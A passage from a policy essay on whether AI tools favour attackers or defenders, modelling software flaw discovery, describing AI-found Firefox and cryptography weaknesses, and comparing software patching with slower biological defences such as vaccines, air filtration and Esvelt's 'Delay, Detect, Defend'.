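For example, suppose a software program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them, *p*. Defenders repair every flaw they find. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which is on average 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

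| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that attackers have at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | More than 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | More than 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides find few flaws, better tools mostly help the attackers, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. The attackers' advantage is greatest when each side finds half of the flaws. After that it shrinks, because the defenders have already repaired most of what the attackers find. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so the defenders are not reasonably safe until they have found nearly all of them.

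Defenders do better than this if they get the best tools first, which a lag between closed and open-weight AI models allows. They do worse if programmers keep adding new flaws or users don't install the fixes. This model of attack and defence assumes that the number of flaws is limited and that defenders can repair them. Both assumptions are fairly reasonable for software but much less so for the human body.

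### Software defences

Defenders have already made good use of early access. In early 2026, an Anthropic model found 22 flaws in the Firefox web browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and Anthropic says Firefox's maker, Mozilla, sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla then got access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The stronger model accounts for only part of this increase, since Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also mentions big improvements in how its engineers used such models.

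No other kind of defence can reach as many people as quickly as a software patch. But attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so anyone who hasn't installed it yet is in more danger than before. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model turned eight of them into working attacks without help. It did the same with eight of 21 Windows patches. Mythos Preview is a closed model, but by the end of October Epoch AI had shown that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could do similar work. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases from patches that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

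Mozilla could reduce that danger by sending repairs to users as soon as it publishes them. Software makers have usually kept a flaw secret while they prepare a repair, but even that may not help much if a rumour is enough to find the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays a programmer's account of finding one with AI agents after hearing only roughly what it was about.

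Some repairs also take years. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public was in no immediate danger. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods, but the two companies had found weaknesses separately, so another developer with a similar model might find them too.

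An ordinary update can't fix this because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, so organizations have to switch to different cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The US government's deadlines are 2030 and 2031 for its most important systems and 2035 for the rest, as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026). If open-weight models matched the discoveries after seven months, most of this work would still be left to do. The switch would also come too late for some secrets, because the US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

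The case still supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. Cryptographers had spent years preparing replacements because they feared quantum computers, which don't yet threaten anyone's messages. Anthropic says the new weaknesses don't affect those replacements, so a defence against one danger turned out to help against another. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) notes that cryptographers design their systems expecting them to become obsolete one day. Most hospitals and power companies don't plan that way, and they are likely to remain exposed longest.

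For most software, spreading defensive AI widely looks like the better long-term policy, with release restricted at first to give defenders a head start of a few months. The worst period will probably be when attackers have good tools and many systems have not yet been repaired.

### Biological defences

Biology is much less favourable to defenders. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. But Britain didn't authorize the first thoroughly tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, until that December. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine. AI can shorten the design stage, which was already short, but it can do less to speed up testing a vaccine on people, building factories, and persuading billions of people to accept an injection.

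CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to cut the time it takes to develop one to 100 days. That would be a great improvement, but an outbreak that began with 100 cases and doubled every week would reach about 2 million cases in that time. People would avoid each other and governments would close borders, which would slow the outbreak, but the vaccine would still arrive after the disease had spread widely. An attacker could also release more than one disease.

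The early access that helped Mozilla is also less useful here. A programmer who finds a flaw can repair it before telling anyone, but a biologist who discovered how to make a disease more dangerous would have no comparable repair to send out, and the discovery itself could help an attacker. Even with more research, the two sides may therefore never reach the stage at which Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win.

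Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, so restrictions are more valuable in biology than in software. Delaying the spread of a cyber ability by six months may only postpone an attack, but screening DNA orders could keep stopping attackers for years after the knowledge became public. Falling prices weaken controls on models much more than controls on materials.

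Some defences work even if nobody knows which disease is coming. Filters and germicidal light can clean indoor air, and monitoring sewage can reveal an outbreak early. These defences would also work against accidents and natural pandemics, and governments could install them before an open-weight model became dangerous. But fitting filters and lights in enough buildings would take years, and Nielsen's point about profit applies to nearly all of these defences.

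The biologist Kevin Esvelt combines the two approaches in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He wants to delay the spread of dangerous knowledge and DNA, detect new diseases early, and give reliable protective equipment to the workers who supply food, water, power and medical care. Everyone else could then stay at home until the danger had passed. Equipping those workers is a far smaller job than vaccinating the world, and governments could do it in advance. Many other people might still die in a severe attack, but a society that kept its food and power supplies would be much less likely to collapse.
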